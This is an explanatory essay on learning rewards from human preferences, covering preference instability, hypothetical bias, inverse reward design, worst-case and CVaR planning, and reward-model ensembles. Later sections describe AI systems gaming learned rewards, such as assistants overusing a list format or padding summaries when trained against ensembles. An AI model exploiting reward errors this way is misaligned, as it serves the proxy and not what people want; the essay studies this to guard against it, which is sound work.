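Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. In the larger of two studies, participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats harder to notice.

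On three of the six repeated pairs, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and individual participants gave their usual answer (the one they chose most often) at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they gave it only 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Even someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would give their "usual answer" about 59% of the time, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

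Participants seem to have changed their answers because the choices were close. When Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, they found people were less consistent on controversial pairs when the two patients had similar scores. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair.

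The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. A person who picks one option 86% of the time behaves as if that option scores about 1.8 points higher than the other. A system that accounts for people sometimes picking the lower-scoring option can average out these mistakes over many questions.

Day-to-day changes in the weights themselves would be more troubling, because they would bias all the answers from one session in the same direction. To check for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

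Sixty answers aren't enough to pin down a model, so some of this disagreement would arise even if people's weights stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule, and models of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of pairs. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% could reflect random slips as well as changing weights.

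### A slip or a change of mind?

In a larger study of kidney choices, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs.

Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system should learn from their earlier answers, or they may have learned from experience what they cared about, in which case it should learn from their later ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as this kind of learning, and ignore arbitrary ones. But both kinds of change can produce the same choices, so the researchers conclude that systems also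 need to know people's reasons.

They then measured how much instability harmed trained models. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights both shifted than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

Part of this harm is unavoidable because the test compared each prediction with another answer from the same person, and no model can reliably predict an answer given almost at random. But random slips alone would keep the error rate steady over time. For three of the four training sessions, the unstable group's errors increased as more questions passed since training. These people's choices were drifting, possibly because of fatigue.

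### Saying yes and meaning it

People can be consistent about an imagined choice and still be wrong about what they would do. Health researchers test this with discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments or services. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies that compared predictions from such surveys with real choices.

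The surveys correctly predicted acceptance for 89% of the people who really accepted an option (the pooled sensitivity), but correctly predicted refusal for only 52% of those who really declined (the pooled specificity). Suppose 100 people accept a vaccine and 100 decline it. The surveys would predict acceptance for 89 of the first group and 48 of the second, so a predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time and a predicted "no" 83% of the time. These figures are rough because the studies varied enormously, and the plausible range for specificity runs from 32% to 72%.

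Economists find that people also overstate how much they would pay for things. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies of what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The stated amount was 2.11 times the real one on average, but a few extreme cases raise that average, and the median was 1.41.

This kind of gap is called hypothetical bias, and it can go in either direction. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues define it as any deviation that arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. They quote a 2019 paper by Krčál and colleagues, which reports that in most studies people value saving travel time much less in surveys than in real life.

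Either kind of bias could mislead the delivery robot. Suppose the true penalty for wet concrete is 1 point per metre. The shortcut then scores −6 − 3 = −9 and beats the detour by 1 point. If people double the penalty when they imagine the situation, the shortcut appears to score −12, and the robot takes the detour. Exaggerating everything equally wouldn't matter, since only the ratios between the weights affect the choice. But the robot would be comparing an accurate weight with an inflated one if it learned about time from real deliveries and about concrete from imagined ones.

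### Mice, strangers and electric shocks

Moral choices are harder to study this way, because researchers can't create a real dilemma in which someone dies. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice instead. Participants saw a cage with five mice and another with one. They were told that the five would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the participants didn't know that.

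Of the 192 people who faced the cages, 16% didn't press the button. In a separate group of 83 who only imagined the situation, 34% said they wouldn't press it. The first group had also answered ten written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Their answers didn't predict who would press the button, but did predict how much doubt and discomfort people felt about their decision.

However, the supposedly real choice didn't fully convince participants, who said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. The test also found no link between written answers and behaviour, but it could easily have missed one weaker than the link in the imagined version. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculate that it had a 97% chance of detecting a link of that strength.

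Later work did find a connection between people's answers to written dilemmas and their real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants decided whether two people or a third person would get a real, painful shock. Answers to the usual written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), 301 people decided which strangers would lose a one-dollar bonus, and their answers to written dilemmas from four or five years earlier helped predict some of their choices. Answers about imagined situations therefore seem to contain some information about behaviour, but not enough to tell what a particular person will do.

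The study with human volunteers also comes closest to testing whether people stand by a choice after experiencing it. Participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks, then faced the same decision again. About a third switched, mainly to share out the pain. This doesn't show that they regretted their first choice, because by then some of the volunteers had already suffered and others hadn't. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would ask participants whether they would make the first choice again, knowing what it was like.

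### How much of this applies to judging a robot?

The kidney studies most resemble preference queries for a robot, because participants compared two options with listed features and the choice affected strangers. The participants were ordinary people with no stake in the outcome, so doctors or patients might have been more or less consistent.

Preference comparisons with obvious answers are as informative as controversial ones. If asked whether a robot should drive through freshly poured concrete, nearly everyone will probably say no, and give the same answer a week later. Many of the questions nobody has thought to ask may be of this kind. Answers to hypothetical questions are much less trustworthy for fine trade-offs, such as whether avoiding slight marks on a path is worth four minutes.

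The results on money apply less directly here, because nobody who answers a question about a robot has to pay. But a similar problem can arise if university staff answer the questions and students wait for the parcels. The staff don't have to wait the extra four minutes, so they may recommend the detour as freely as survey respondents promise money they won't have to hand over. A designer shouldn't simply halve the penalty for concrete, because the twofold exaggeration is an average over very different goods.

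How people behave is also a questionable standard for judging a robot. A person might say that a delivery robot should go around a child's chalk drawing, then walk across it themselves when late for a train. They may have done so because they were in a hurry, and the robot should probably follow what they said. Whether they would still give the same instruction after seeing its results matters more here than whether they would follow it themselves.

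### Why clever questions can get worse answers

Methods that choose questions by how informative they are tend to make these problems worse. A question about two options of nearly equal value can reveal a lot about where a person's preference switches from one to the other, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people are least consistent on such questions. A search for environments where plausible rewards conflict may also produce strange situations nobody has experienced.

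In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to compare two active learning methods with random questioning. One method asked about the pair of options that its current estimate placed closest to a tie, and the other chose questions by information gain.

In one experiment, the simulated people changed their weights partway through. With five features, the information-gain method often recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods that use earlier answers to choose the next question often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Outdated answers affected their choice of new questions as well as their estimates, whereas random questions don't depend on earlier answers.

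The kind of noise also affected the results. When simulated people had fixed weights but made mistakes in answering, information gain kept its advantage even if mistakes were common. When the weights varied from one question to the next, both methods lost most of their advantage unless the variation was small. The advantage also shrank when the simulated people used features or rules that the learner couldn't represent. Real people may well do all of these things, but the simulations don't show how much.

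Not every method seeks out close calls, and the maximum-regret questions of Wilde and colleagues tend to avoid them.

A robot can also overestimate how much it will learn by asking people about a situation they have to imagine. By the Bradley-Terry formula, asking about the shortcut over wet concrete provides 0.40 bits of information on average. But if people who have to imagine wet concrete give the wrong answer a quarter of the time, whichever answer is right, the question provides only 0.07 bits. A robot that doesn't know about these errors will prefer this question to many about familiar situations that would teach it more.

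### How a shaky answer becomes a confident error

The larger danger comes after the person answers. Before asking, the robot puts the probability that wet concrete is harmful at 10%. The table shows this probability after one answer, for a robot that trusts the Bradley-Terry formula and for one that expects a wrong answer a quarter of the time.

| Answer | Chance of harm, trusting the formula | Chance of harm, allowing for 25% errors |
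|---|---|---|
| "Take the shortcut" | 0.004% | 3.6% |
| "Take the detour" | 86% | 25% |

Suppose the person reads "wet concrete", pictures a path after rain, and recommends the shortcut. The robot that trusts the formula now estimates about a 1 in 26,000 chance that concrete is harmful, when 1 in 28 would be reasonable. It was uncertain before the question, but now it has no reason to be careful or to ask again, and its records show that a person approved the route.

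The opposite answer can also mislead the robot. At 86%, the robot takes the detour. At 25%, the shortcut's expected score is −6 − 0.25 × 12 = −9, which is better than the detour's −10. If concrete is in fact harmless, one mistaken answer makes the trusting robot lose 4 points on every such delivery.

The formula works especially badly when the stakes are high. It assumes that people make few mistakes when the difference between options is large, which is sensible when they understand both options, as the obvious kidney pairs suggest. But if each metre of concrete loses 400 points, the formula gives a mistaken approval of the shortcut a probability of almost zero. Someone picturing the wrong kind of concrete can make that mistake just as easily as when the stakes are lower.

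### Getting answers that deserve more trust

Researchers have developed several ways to improve answers to hypothetical questions. They may warn people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate, count only the answers people say they are sure of, or persuade people that their answers will have real consequences. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, stated payments were on average 1.42 times real ones (median 1.08) in studies that used such techniques, and 2.52 times (median 1.58) in studies that didn't. The two sets of studies differed in other ways, but the reduction in exaggeration was also significant in a statistical model that allowed for some of those differences.

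A robot's designer can use the last technique honestly, by telling people that the robot will act on what they say. The designer can also choose people whom the result will affect, such as the students waiting for the parcels.

Asking again at a different time helps with random slips, and Boerstler and colleagues recommend it for difficult questions with serious consequences. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and the slips are independent, the majority of three answers matches the usual one about 95% of the time, though this triples the number of questions. Repetition doesn't help with a person who pictures a rainy path every time. Their answers will be consistent, and a robot that treats the three answers as independent will become even more confident of the same error.

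A picture or simulation could correct that misunderstanding immediately. More realistic depictions may also bring moral judgements closer to behaviour. Bostyn et al. cite virtual-reality studies in which people chose to harm one to spare several more often than in written dilemmas. The real mice changed people's choices in the same direction. In driving simulators, participants can even sit through the delay and pay a real toll.

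But designers and systems like ReQueST can't depict environments they have no information about. Explanations that direct attention to one feature, like those of Merker and colleagues, can also make people give that feature too much weight.

The robot can also allow for more error in its calculations, as in the last column of the table. The 25% there is invented, but a designer could estimate a real figure by asking people to imagine crossing familiar surfaces, such as lawn, and comparing their answers with their reactions to real crossings. Haghani and colleagues list a related technique that uses real choices to correct estimates from hypothetical ones. The designer would still be guessing that people imagine concrete as accurately as lawn.

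Finally, people could be allowed not to choose. In the kidney studies, participants had to pick a patient even if they had no preference, which may explain some of the changed answers. Boerstler and colleagues suggest modelling such indecision explicitly.

For the delivery robot, a single "undecided" button would mix up two different answers. If a person understands the situation and finds the two routes equally good, their answer implies a penalty of about 1.33 points per metre of concrete, which is more precise information than choosing either route would give. If they can't picture the situation, their answer gives no information about concrete. The robot therefore needs a separate "I can't tell" button, and pressing it should leave the chance of harm at 10%.

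## What can a system do with a reward it knows to be uncertain?

If nobody can say whether the delivery robot should cross wet concrete, it reaches the concrete with its original 10% probability that crossing is harmful. It must still choose between the shortcut, which scores −6 if crossing is harmless and −18 if it is harmful, and the detour, which scores −10 either way.

### Why the average ignores the uncertainty

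The usual rule is to take the route with the highest expected score. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this has a simple consequence:

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

The left side averages a route's scores under every candidate set of weights, while the right side scores the route once using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximises expected reward therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average weights.

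This is why the shortcut averaged −7.2 both with a 10% chance of losing 4 points per metre and with a 0.1% chance of losing 400. It would score the same if the robot were certain that the penalty was 0.4 points per metre. The robot takes the shortcut in all three cases, even though its knowledge of the penalty is very different in each.

A cautious robot could instead compare the worst cases, which are −18 for the shortcut and −10 for the detour, and take the detour. The detour scores 4 points lower than the shortcut if concrete is harmless and 8 points higher if it isn't. On average, it scores 2.8 points lower.

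The shortcut is better on average only while the chance of harm is below one in three. The 10% figure is a guess that has never been checked against anyone's answer, so a designer who can't rule out one in three has a good reason for caution. Going by the average would be hard to argue against if the 10% were well founded and the points captured everything people care about, including how much they would mind a ruined path.

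### Treating a written reward as evidence

Caution helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. If the robot learns from preference queries and none of them involve concrete, the likelihood is flat in the reward for concrete, so the posterior keeps the prior's uncertainty about it. A proxy reward, however, assigns a definite value to everything, so a designer who never thought about concrete has in effect given it a reward of zero.

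Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, treats the proxy only as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. He and Dragan borrowed its formula for how likely a designer is to write a given proxy. Bayes' rule turns that formula into a posterior over the true weights w:

P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

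Here P(w) is the prior, φ̃ is the average feature list of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and β is higher for a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) compares the designer's proxy with these alternatives. Without this step, the robot would favour lenient weights, because a low penalty for lawn gives every route a high score whatever the designer wrote.

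If a campus has no concrete, the weight on concrete drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), so the robot keeps its prior over that weight, whatever number the designer gave it.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would require planning behaviour for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over possible trajectories, which amounts to inverse reinforcement learning from β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces.

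### Four ways to meet lava

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the simulated designer had not considered. There were four versions:

| Version | What the robot measures | Why the proxy can fail |
|---|---|---|
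| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Training never tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with its own terrain indicators | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, which vary with the terrain | The designer fitted the proxy to examples of grass, dirt and target only |
| Classifier features | Labels from a classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target | The classifier has to give lava one of those labels |

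The robot planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from its posterior. It touched lava in far fewer runs than a robot that followed the proxy literally. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

In the version with raw observations, the robot had no lava detector. The readings from lava differed from those of familiar terrain, and rewards that penalised such readings fitted the designer's proxy as well as rewards that didn't. A delivery robot whose feature list omits concrete might likewise become cautious about an unusual reflection, if its reward can depend on raw sensor readings. A classifier that reports only "path" would discard the reflection before the reward could use it.

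The experiment counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, for example, a weighted sum of the three probably couldn't express what people want.

### The worst case for a step or for a whole route

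"Worst case" can mean two things. The robot can look for the candidate reward that makes the whole route look worst:

choose the route that maximises min over w of w·φ(route)

Or it can look for the worst candidate separately at each step and add up the results:

choose the route that maximises the sum over steps of min over w of w·φ(step)

Suppose the robot has two candidate rewards, both of which deduct 1 point per minute. One also deducts 4 points per metre of wet concrete, and the other deducts 4 points per metre of gravel. A 6-minute route crosses one metre of each surface, and a 12-minute route stays on familiar paths. Under either candidate, the short route scores −10 and the long route scores −12, so a robot that compares worst-case scores for whole routes takes the short one. A robot that assumes the worst case separately at each step scores the short route at −14 and takes the long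 one, even though neither candidate penalises both surfaces.

The second method was substantially more reliable in preliminary tests, even though it seems needlessly pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the extra pessimism makes up for the robot's limited sample of candidates. To judge whole routes properly, the robot needs a single candidate that captures the worst case for every terrain at once, whereas to judge steps it needs only one suitable candidate per terrain.

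### Worse than what?

Preferences determine only differences in reward, so the designer's choice of where to put zero is arbitrary. That choice doesn't affect a robot that maximises average reward, but it can reverse the decision of a robot that plans for the worst case.

The table scores both routes against three baselines. The first is zero minutes and zero concrete, as before. Each of the other two is one of the routes, whose score under each candidate reward is subtracted from both routes' scores under that reward.

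| Measured from | Shortcut, harmless / harmful | Detour, harmless / harmful | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero minutes, zero concrete | −6 / −18 | −10 / −10 | Detour |
| The detour | +4 / −8 | 0 / 0 | Detour |
| The shortcut | 0 / 0 | −4 / +8 | Shortcut |

The robot's beliefs are the same in every row. In the last row, the shortcut can't lose anything because it is the reference for comparison, while the detour could lose 4 points. The robot chooses whichever option is the reference unless another scores higher under every candidate reward.

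Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. If the reference is the robot's initial state, the robot tends to stay there when its uncertainty is high. If it is the average behaviour from training, the robot tends to repeat familiar behaviour. The third reference is the logarithm of a sum over all possible trajectories. Comparing a trajectory with this reference roughly measures how far it falls short of the best one under the same reward.

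The average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map apart from the lava. The paper suggests that the right choice will depend on the situation. A delivery robot's normal past route at least has the advantage that people have already lived with the results.

### Averaging the bad cases

Planning for the worst case gives a one-in-a-billion candidate as much influence as a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average score over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. With α = 0.95, for example, it averages the worst 5%. Its general formula is:

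CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)]

X is the score of a policy under a reward drawn from the posterior, and for a continuous distribution the best σ is the score that separates the worst cases from the rest. The system then chooses the policy that maximises:

λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α(X)

The delivery robot considers only the average when λ = 1 and only the bad cases when λ = 0. At α = 0.95, the bad cases are the worst 5%. For the shortcut, these all score −18, so the robot takes the detour if λ is below 0.74. If it averaged the worst 20% instead, half of those cases would score −18 and half −6, for an average of −12, which is still worse than the detour. With λ = 0, the robot takes the shortcut only if it averages more than the worst 30%.

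CVaR also accounts for rare disasters. With the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 400 points per metre, the shortcut scores −1,206 in the bad case. Value at risk, a simpler measure, uses only the score at the boundary of the worst 5%. That score is −6, with or without the disaster. CVaR averages the scores across the worst 5%, including the disaster, which gives −30, and the robot takes the detour for any λ below about 0.88.

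This protection works only if the computation finds the bad case. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues represent the posterior with 2,000 sampled rewards. A sample that size would miss a candidate reward with a one-in-a-thousand probability about 14% of the time, and the robot would then take the shortcut with no sign of a problem.

One of the paper's experiments concerns ageing factory machines. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while neglecting a machine usually costs little but occasionally a great deal, especially when it is old. The system never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values slightly reduced expected reward but greatly improved results in the bad cases.

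In another experiment, a demonstrator crossed a grid while avoiding red cells, but never visited one corner. The system had to decide whether an agent starting in that corner should take a shortcut through red cells. With λ = 0, it chose the shortcut because some plausible rewards also penalized white cells, which made a long detour around the red cells look risky too.

Brown and colleagues also tried a version that scores each policy relative to the demonstrator's score under the same reward. The demonstrator had walked on white cells, so high penalties for white lowered both scores. The risk of red remained, and with λ = 0 the system avoided red completely. The change of reference point had again changed the decision, this time in a way most people would probably find sensible. Brown and colleagues stress that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

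### Several reward models instead of one

A reward model for text has too many parameters for an exact posterior. Developers often train several models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose five models score three replies:

| Rule | Reply A: 3, 3, 3, 3, −4 | Reply B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Reply C: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
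| Lowest score | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

If the choice is between A and B, the mean selects A and the two cautious rules select B. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

cautious score = −τ × log E[e^(−r/τ)]

Here r is a score drawn from the ensemble, and a smaller τ means more caution. The result approaches the mean score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2τ from the mean.

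Reply A's scores don't follow a bell curve. At τ = 5 this hardly matters, since the exact formula and the variance rule both give about 0.6. At τ = 0.5, the exact formula gives −3.2 but the variance rule gives −8.2, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance rule can be too pessimistic in this way. They still recommend it as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution.

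The reference-point problem also arises here. Comparisons fix only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. The lowest score might then always come from the model with the lowest constant, regardless of the replies. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero. *RewardUQ* uses a similar penalty and notes that developers often forget this step.

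### Do the models disagree where none has data?

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty about wet concrete only if its members disagree about it, which depends on how they were trained. Five linear rewards fitted with the usual L2 penalty would all give concrete a weight of zero, so the ensemble would appear confident about it.

*RewardUQ* describes an ensemble that avoids this by penalising each member for moving away from its own random starting point rather than from zero. Where the training data don't constrain them, the members keep their random differences. Another method it covers computes uncertainty from the feature differences in the training comparisons, so the reward stays uncertain in directions those comparisons don't cover. Both methods add small components to a fixed language model, so they can't help if that model represents wet and dry concrete identically.

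*RewardUQ* compared several methods and found none consistently best. The size and choice of the starting model mattered most, and a model already trained to score replies usually gave better results than a general one. The paper didn't test any of the methods while a chatbot was training against the reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models whose members differed from the start of pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. In one summarisation test, a system picked the best of several candidates, and a larger reward model compared its choice with an ordinary summary. The choice won 90% of the time with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second and 85.3% with a single model. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any more cautious rule, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the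 other rules.

But the ensemble's members also shared mistakes. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies used a certain list format. After training against the ensemble, the assistant used it in roughly half its replies. In a summarization task, training doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when the choice between two replies is close, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

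All the models could be wrong about Reply C in the table above. Each gives it 2 points, so every rule selects it, even if people would hate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or an automatic check of the answer, can distinguish the two cases.

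Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding members. If J models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as this many independent models would:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

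In another test, five models each scored 32 attempted answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, and no cautious or weighted rule was significantly better. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the attempted answers were correct, so there were few successes to compare.

Some methods attach a range to each reward score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ranges that widen where data are sparse and that contain the right score with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the ones used for calibration, meaning that they could have come from the same batch. A new environment breaks that assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies when it would be most useful.

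### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

A single reward model can also learn to be cautious. In PET, the method of Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, the system generates several replies to each prompt and picks the one that the reward model scores highest. Training then lowers that reply's score relative to the reply of a reference policy, while a second term keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons:

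minimise [score of the best-scoring replies − score of the reference replies] + β × error on the human comparisons

In this formula, β sets how much fitting the comparisons matters. Suppose no comparison involved concrete, and the best-scoring routes cross more of it than the reference routes do. Lowering the weight on concrete then reduces the first term without increasing the error, so training will lower that weight until something else limits it. Because the reference policy is the point of comparison, the system becomes cautious about whatever that policy doesn't do.

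Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, and a language model compared each summary with a human one. Developers normally prevent a model from exploiting errors in the reward by adding a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting far from its original behaviour. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
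|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one did not. But the best results for the two rewards differ by only 0.6 points, so on this task PET mainly replaced the KL penalty with pessimism as a form of caution. PET had a clearer advantage at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 95.0 for the best alternative. The models were small, and the theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is among those the model can represent.

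Staying close to familiar behaviour may also lead a model to exploit its reward more in later training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, set at three strengths, then trained it further against an ensemble of reward models. The strongest penalty was followed by the most exploitation of the reward, 146 on their measure against 31 for the weakest. Three settings are very few, though. The paper's explanation is that a strong penalty makes replies less varied and less like the reward models' training data, but its own measurements found almost equal variety at all three settings, and replies closer to that data.

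### What caution costs and where it fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefit the robot passed up. Brown and colleagues reply that caution should suit the application. A self-driving car should slow down for an unknown object on the road, while a robot vacuum can cross an unknown floor pattern. That is reasonable, but someone must judge in advance how much harm an unfamiliar thing could do, which is part of what the robot doesn't know.

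Every method here also depends on the prior, because no answer has ever changed the robot's beliefs about concrete. Planning for the worst case needs only a list of candidate rewards, so adding one absurd candidate can reverse the decision. CVaR is much less sensitive to absurd candidates, but it needs a probability for each one, which the designer supplies. A prior based on earlier tasks would be better than a guess, but it would still provide little information about a surface that none of those tasks involved.

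Too much caution can paralyse a system. Suppose a route crosses ten unfamiliar surfaces, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing 4 points. The average loss is 4 points. The worst case is a loss of 40, but it has only a one in ten billion chance of happening. A robot that plans for the worst case would accept almost any detour, or never leave the depot. CVaR at α = 0.95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is about 13 points. A robot that plans with this figure is still cautious but able to work.

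Measuring a system's performance against a demonstrator's also helps. As *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains, the system can then imitate the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the reward and try to do better where it is confident. The delivery robot would have a sensible default as long as a familiar route was available, but it would have nothing to imitate if the only way to the library now crossed wet concrete.

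None of this helps if no plausible reward penalises the danger. For ensembles, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that taking the lowest score protects a system as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. If the delivery robot's prior gave concrete no chance of being harmful, the shortcut would score −6 on average, in the worst case and by CVaR, and the robot would take it under any of these rules. Designers can make this less likely by letting the reward depend on raw sensor readings, or by building an ensemble from models with different pretraining, though neither measure guarantees that any candidate reward will penalise the danger.

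## When should a deployed system stop and ask?

When the delivery robot reaches the wet concrete, it can stop and ask someone whether to take the shortcut or the detour. This is a deployment-time query. Nobody has to imagine the situation in advance, because the robot can send a picture of it. But asking interrupts a person who may be busy, so the robot can't ask about everything.

A reasonable rule is to ask only if earlier answers don't cover the situation and plausible rewards would lead to different actions.

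### Why one condition isn't enough

A robot that asked about everything new would stop for a repainted door. It would also ask about wet concrete when the answer couldn't change its route. For example, if the only detour takes 20 minutes and scores −20, the shortcut across the concrete is better because it scores −18 even if crossing is harmful.

A robot that asked whenever plausible rewards disagreed would ask too many questions. For example, after many answers, its estimate of the penalty for crossing lawn might still range from 0.45 to 0.55 points per metre. A six-minute route over four metres of lawn would then score between −7.8 and −8.2, while an eight-minute route on paths would score −8. The plausible rewards disagree about which route is better, but choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.2 points. People are also least consistent when they answer such close comparisons.

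Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, state the second condition exactly. Under their rule, the system lists the acceptable actions for each set of preferences that fits what it knows. If some action is on every list, the system should take it. If every list has at least one action but no action is on all of them, the system should ask. For example, a group choosing an apartment needn't settle a disputed preference if they would choose the same apartment either way. If no apartment meets the budget, asking about preferences can't help, and the system should propose relaxing a constraint. The rule ignores probabilities and stakes, so a system following it would still ask about the near-tie over lawn.

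A robot with an accurate reward posterior could replace both conditions with the value of information, which is zero for the 20-minute detour and tiny for the near-tie. But if the robot's learned rewards all give concrete a default weight of zero, they all favor the shortcut, and the calculated value of asking is also zero. A separate check for newness can show that this agreement may be unreliable. The robot can then return to its original 10% chance of harm before deciding whether to ask.

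### Caution makes an answer more valuable

With the original 10-minute detour, the value of a truthful answer depends on what the robot would do without one:

| Robot | Average score without asking | Average score after a truthful answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the average | −7.2 (shortcut) | −6.4 | 0.8 |
| Plans for the worst case | −10 (detour) | −6.4 | 3.6 |

The cautious robot gains more from an answer because its detour is unnecessary nine times out of ten. If answering burdens the person by the equivalent of 2 points and the answer applies to only one delivery, the cautious robot should ask and the other robot shouldn't. The cautious robot is still protected if nobody replies, and a reply lets it recover most of the points it would lose by being cautious.

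The 3.6 points are an average. If the cautious robot also judged questions by their worst case, it would see no benefit in asking, because its worst score is −10 whether or not it asks. The designer should therefore let it plan routes for the worst case but value questions by the average.

The figure also assumes that the robot treats the answer as final. If people are wrong a quarter of the time, an answer of "take the shortcut" leaves a 1 in 28 chance of harm, and a strict worst-case planner would still take the detour. A robot that averages the worst 5% of cases would also take the detour, but it would switch to the shortcut if a second person independently agreed.

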